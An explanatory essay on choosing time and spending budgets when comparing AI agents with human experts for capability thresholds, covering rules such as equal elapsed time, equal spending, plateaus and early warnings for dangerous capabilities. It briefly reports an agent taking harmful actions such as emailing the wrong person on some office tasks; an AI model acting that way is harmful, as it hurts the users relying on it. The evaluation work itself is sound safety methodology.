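A capability threshold is a stated level of performance at which a developer declares that an AI system can do something, often with consequences for the system's release. A threshold that compares the system with people needs a rule for how long each side may work. Evaluators mostly choose among five: equal elapsed time, equal spending, the time the job normally allows, time until each side stops improving, and publishing both score curves instead of a single result. No rule suits every threshold, because thresholds test different claims. Testing whether an agent can replace a worker requires the time that worker normally gets, but testing whether it exceeds the best experts requires much more human time.

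### Equal elapsed time

AtCoder's contests give everyone the same amount of time, and Jaffe and Sherburn gave experts and models the same 120-hour limit. An equal time limit is easy to state and check, and it fits work with a real deadline, such as when a company needs a newly found security flaw in its software repaired by the next day.

However, equal hours can allow very different amounts of work. An agent doesn't sleep, and its owner can run as many copies as they will pay for. Elapsed time also includes delays unrelated to ability. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, model providers' outages and usage limits delayed 0.8% of runs by more than 100 minutes each. A delay that long hardly matters in a 120-hour test, but it would use up most of a two-hour one.

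### Equal spending

METR proposes an expenditure horizon, which compares people and agents at equal spending. It argues that an AI company choosing between researchers and agents cares about what each dollar buys. A spending limit also covers parallel copies and experiments, since both cost money.

Equal spending has the drawback that the result depends on wages and prices. An expert in a low-wage country could beat an agent at a budget where an equally good expert in San Francisco would lose. It can also require budgets that nobody would choose in practice. To match the cost of one expert's attempt in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, an evaluator would have to run Claude Opus 5.5 about 32 times.

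The crossing point also differs from how much money an agent saves. In its review of capability metrics, METR defines the saving as the largest gap between what it would cost people to reach a score and what it costs the agent. In the invented example where the agent's and human's curves cross at $725, the saving is largest after the agent has worked for about 4.1 hours, at a cost of $41. A person would need $715 to reach the same score, so the agent saves $674. The saving is close to the crossing point here only because the agent is so cheap and its score levels off so quickly.

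### What an agent-hour costs

The cost of an agent-hour can mean what it costs to run the agent for an hour, or to have it do work that would take a person an hour. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the median model run lasted 48 hours. If Opus 5.5's runs were about that long, its $282 per attempt comes to roughly $6 per hour of running. The experts cost about $136 per hour worked, including computing. A five-day run by one of METR's speedrun agents cost $10,000, or $83 an hour. This is far more than Opus 5.5 cost, mainly because each METR agent had 32 processors instead of one.

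An agent costs more per hour of human work it replaces as it runs out of improvements to make. METR assumes that people need about 16.7 hours, at $150 an hour, to speed up the training run by 1%. The table applies that rate to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.8.

| Agent's spending | Gain | Human hours for the same gain | Agent's cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 0.12% | 2 | $60 |
| $3,300 | 1.32% | 22 | $150 |
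| $10,000 | About 1.5% | 25 | $400 |

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a related concern about the long-term trend. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), he argues that newer training methods help mainly by letting models use longer outputs productively, so users must pay for more computing on each task to get the benefit. If he is right, record results could come from agents too expensive for ordinary use.

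Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that larger tasks cost more for people too. Suppose one model does a two-hour task for $10 and its successor does an eight-hour task for $40. At $150 an hour, a person would cost $300 for the first task and $1,200 for the second, so each model costs about 3% as much as the person. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, though it illustrates the point with invented data.

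AISI's finding that token use rises roughly in proportion to human time supports Redwood Research's view. But the speedrun figures show that costs can still exceed human wages once an agent's progress slows. An evaluator therefore needs to know how fast an agent's score is still improving before quoting an hourly cost.

Prices also fall quickly for work that models can already do. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a test of office tasks, found that Qwen3.5 outperformed GPT-4, the best model of 2024, at about a hundredth of the cost. The best results still cost more, with Claude Fable 5 completing 97.7% of the tasks at $0.355 each and Opus 4.8 completing 96.2% at $0.182.

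The result of a threshold based on spending can therefore change without any change in the model. In preliminary experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn cut the cost of running the tested model about fivefold, without affecting its performance, by reusing text it had already processed. Developers who use an equal-spending threshold should give the date of its prices and recalculate the result when prices change.

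### The time the job normally allows

A fair threshold should give the agent and the person the time each would have in practice. CAMELYON16 followed this rule when it gave pathologists two hours for 129 slides. The comparison then measures what an employer or a hospital would get from each side, and the rule keeps an evaluator from picking an unrealistic time limit that happens to favour one of them.

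A budget based on normal time is hard to set because normal time depends on who usually does the work. METR's contractors took many times as long as its own staff to make the same repairs. Normal time will also change as people start working with AI.

For tests of dangerous capabilities, the relevant time budget is that of a potential attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drawing on 2025 recommendations about human baselines by Kevin Wei and colleagues, advises test designers to match an attacker's working conditions where possible. A five-hour limit on a biology task may be normal for a contractor but too short to represent an attacker, who could have months.

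### Time until each side stops improving

Kwa and colleagues gave agents enough tokens for their success rates to level off. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which more compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. Both aim to measure what a model can do without the evaluator's budget limiting the result.

McFadyen and colleagues warn that the test itself can create a plateau, so an evaluator could stop too soon. METR adds that some performance curves never level off. Finding a plateau is even harder with people, because evaluators could have to pay experts for months before the experts stop improving. In practice, evaluators often let only the agent reach its plateau, as Kwa and colleagues did.

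### Publishing both curves

AISI recommends publishing scores over a range of budgets, because a single score may not show how much a model would improve with more compute. Noam Brown makes the same proposal in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* and wants developers' safety frameworks to account for realistic uses that involve very large amounts of compute.

Curves can also show how an agent's strengths change with the time budget. Kimi K3 scored best on tasks derived from AutomationBench when Luo and colleagues gave it 45 minutes per task, but on tasks derived from Terminal-Bench-Science when they gave it 180 minutes.

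However, a rule for when to delay a release can't use a whole curve. If the curves cross, someone has to decide which time budget matters, and a developer that decides after seeing the results can choose the one that suits it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to say what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they recorded this before the test. Developers could likewise publish both curves but commit in advance to the time budget that decides the outcome.

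### Where the verdict changes

The table applies the four rules that can determine a winner to the invented example and to two tests of Claude Opus 4.8 (METR's speedrun and Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal).

| Rule | Invented example | Speedrun | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal elapsed time | Agent up to 7.25 hours, then human | Agent at two days, people at five | About level |
| Equal spending | Agent up to $725, then human | Agent up to $3,300, then people | Very probably the agent |
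| Normal time for the job | Agent if it is 4 hours, human if it is 8 | About level at three working days | No normal time exists |
| Until each side stops improving | Human | Probably people | Unknown |

If the maximum score in the invented example is 1, the human reaches it after 13.5 hours, long after the agent's score has levelled off, and wins under the plateau rule. Publishing both curves would show that the lead changes only once.

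The elapsed-time results for the speedrun depend on the assumptions that the agent spends its money evenly and a person works eight hours a day. After two days, the person has worked 16 hours and gained about 1%, and the agent has gained at least 1.3%. After five days, the person has gained 2.4% and the agent about 1.5%. If the evaluator compares them by hours worked instead of days elapsed, the person is already ahead at 40 hours, which the agent reaches before the end of the second day.

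The six speedrun records that METR asked about took 24 hours each on average, which is a reasonable estimate of the normal time. At METR's rate, a person gains about 1.4% in that time, which is too close to the agent's result to tell which is better. People probably win under the plateau rule, because progress in the contest showed no sign of levelling off over the period METR studied.

In TasteVal, Opus 4.8 roughly tied with the best experts under the same limits on elapsed and processor time, with final scores 1.01 times theirs. But an Opus 4.8 attempt cost only about $290 ($190 for the models and $100 for the processor), while an expert's attempt cost $9,123. An expert with a $290 budget could work for less than two and a half hours. An evaluator could also spend the $9,123 on about 31 runs of Opus 4.8 and keep the best result, which would very probably beat the experts, since a single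 run already ties with them.

Even that comparison understates the human cost. An average of three experts attempted each task, so finding the best one cost about $27,000 per task.

The choice of rule matters much less for Opus 5.5, which beat the best experts on score, processor time and cost. It matters most when a model and the experts perform similarly, which is also when a developer is most likely to dispute whether the model has crossed a threshold.

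### Matching the budget to the claim

An evaluator testing whether an agent can replace a particular worker should use the time the job normally allows and also compare costs, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research requires. Researchers usually spend days or weeks on a problem, so beating one given two hours would be weak evidence that the agent could replace them. If the company normally expects results in a month, an agent that loses to a researcher given a year might still be able to replace that researcher.

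The cost of an agent also includes checking its work. Claude Fable 5 took a harmful action, such as emailing the wrong person, on 1.9% of the tasks in *WorkBench Revisited*, or about 13 of the 690. If a reviewer earning $60 an hour spent one minute checking each task, each check would cost $1, almost three times the agent's own cost per task. METR cites GDPval, a 2025 test of economically valuable work, as one that does count expert review and rework.

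To support a claim that an agent exceeds the best experts, a developer must give the experts generous time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* says that getting the best from people may take extra time, suitable tools and strong incentives. A two-hour test would mostly show that experts start slowly. But the time can't be unlimited, because a group of experts with ten years might beat almost any agent. A reasonable limit is the longest that leading experts would spend on such a problem, and the agent should get an equally generous token budget. The developer should state the limit in the claim, for example "better than the best of ten experts given 200 hours".

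### Early warnings, false alarms and late alarms

An early warning is meant instead to give a developer time to prepare before a model becomes dangerous. It may have to trigger when agents lead only at short budgets, because an attacker could run many short tasks at once. If a harmful project consisted of 400 separate two-hour tasks, one person would need 100 working days to finish it. A hundred copies of an agent that can do each task could finish in eight hours, even if no copy could work usefully for more than two hours at a time.

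The objection is that many projects don't divide up this way. Jaffe and Sherburn note that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while more processors only allow more experiments in each round. Errors also add up when each step depends on the one before. An agent that succeeds at 90% of steps would complete a chain of 20 steps only 12% of the time. If it could detect each failure and try once more, with the same chance of success, it would complete 82% of such chains. The danger from short-task ability therefore depends partly on how easily the agent can check its work.

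An alarm based on short time budgets can easily be false. Such an alarm would have gone off in 2024, when agents outperformed human experts on RE-Bench at two hours but not at eight. Frequent false alarms delay useful products and may lead staff to ignore the warnings. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that a model can also look riskier than it is when a human baseline fails to get good performance from people.

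A very long time limit for the human creates the opposite danger, a warning that comes too late. In the invented example, a human with 13.5 hours gets a perfect score, so there would be no warning until the agent also got a perfect score. With no time limit for the human, Anthropic's hiring test would have given no warning about Claude Opus 4.5, which matched the best two-hour human score. A small token budget for the agent can also delay the warning, because it understates what the newest models can do.

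Developers can reduce both dangers by responding differently to results at different time budgets. A win at two hours could trigger longer tests and preparation of safeguards. Restrictions on release could wait until the agent also did well at long budgets, or until specialists judged that a dangerous project could be split into short tasks. This would make a false alarm less disruptive, although developers would need to finish the longer tests before release.

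How early the warning should come depends on how fast models improve. On TasteVal, the best models' efficiency in using compute for experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.7 to 5 months). If that continued, a threshold set at a quarter of the experts' efficiency would give about six months' notice before models matched them. Final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months, so a developer that tracked only those scores could greatly overestimate how much time it had.

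### What evaluators should report

Any of these rules can mislead if readers don't know how the evaluator tested people. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, evaluators should report at least the time allowed and the tools available. For full credit, they should also report how they motivated participants and how long participants actually spent on a typical question.

*ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological capabilities relevant to biosecurity, reports many of these details. Its human participants had a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, as well as at least one year of experience in molecular biology or cloning and two years in Python programming. They had up to five hours per task and received $200 for each one they finished. The evaluators banned AI assistance and checked for it by reviewing screenshots and comparing submissions with AI answers.

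Because the fee was flat, someone who finished a task in one hour earned $200 an hour, while someone who used all five hours earned $40 an hour. This gave participants a reason to stop early, so their scores may be lower than five hours of determined work would produce. Reporting the time they used would help readers judge whether this happened.

Wei and colleagues recommend choosing the number of participants with a power calculation, which estimates how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Suppose an evaluator knows the agent's average score precisely and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference from the human average, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 32 people. With three people, the difference would have to be at least 1.6 standard deviations, even under favourable assumptions.

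Evaluators should also state whether each side knew its time limit and scoring method. They should say how many attempts each side made and whether the reported result is the average or the best of them. If it is the best, they should say whether they picked it before or after seeing the final scores.

An account of the agent's cost should cover failed and discarded attempts, experiments, other models that helped, human intervention, and limits on tokens and turns. TasteVal's experts spent 4 to 16 hours reading beforehand, which is worth $476 to $1,904 at $119 an hour, so a comparison of spending should also make clear whether those hours are included.

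When tasks would take people months, a human baseline may be too expensive. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers without one to explain why and to offer another comparison, such as a score that independent experts consider worrying. It warns against comparing only with earlier models, because each new model may look like a small step even as overall ability becomes dangerous.

Developers don't yet report these details consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the *STREAM* standard. All three reports included several of the recommended details, but they covered many inconsistently and all omitted a few.
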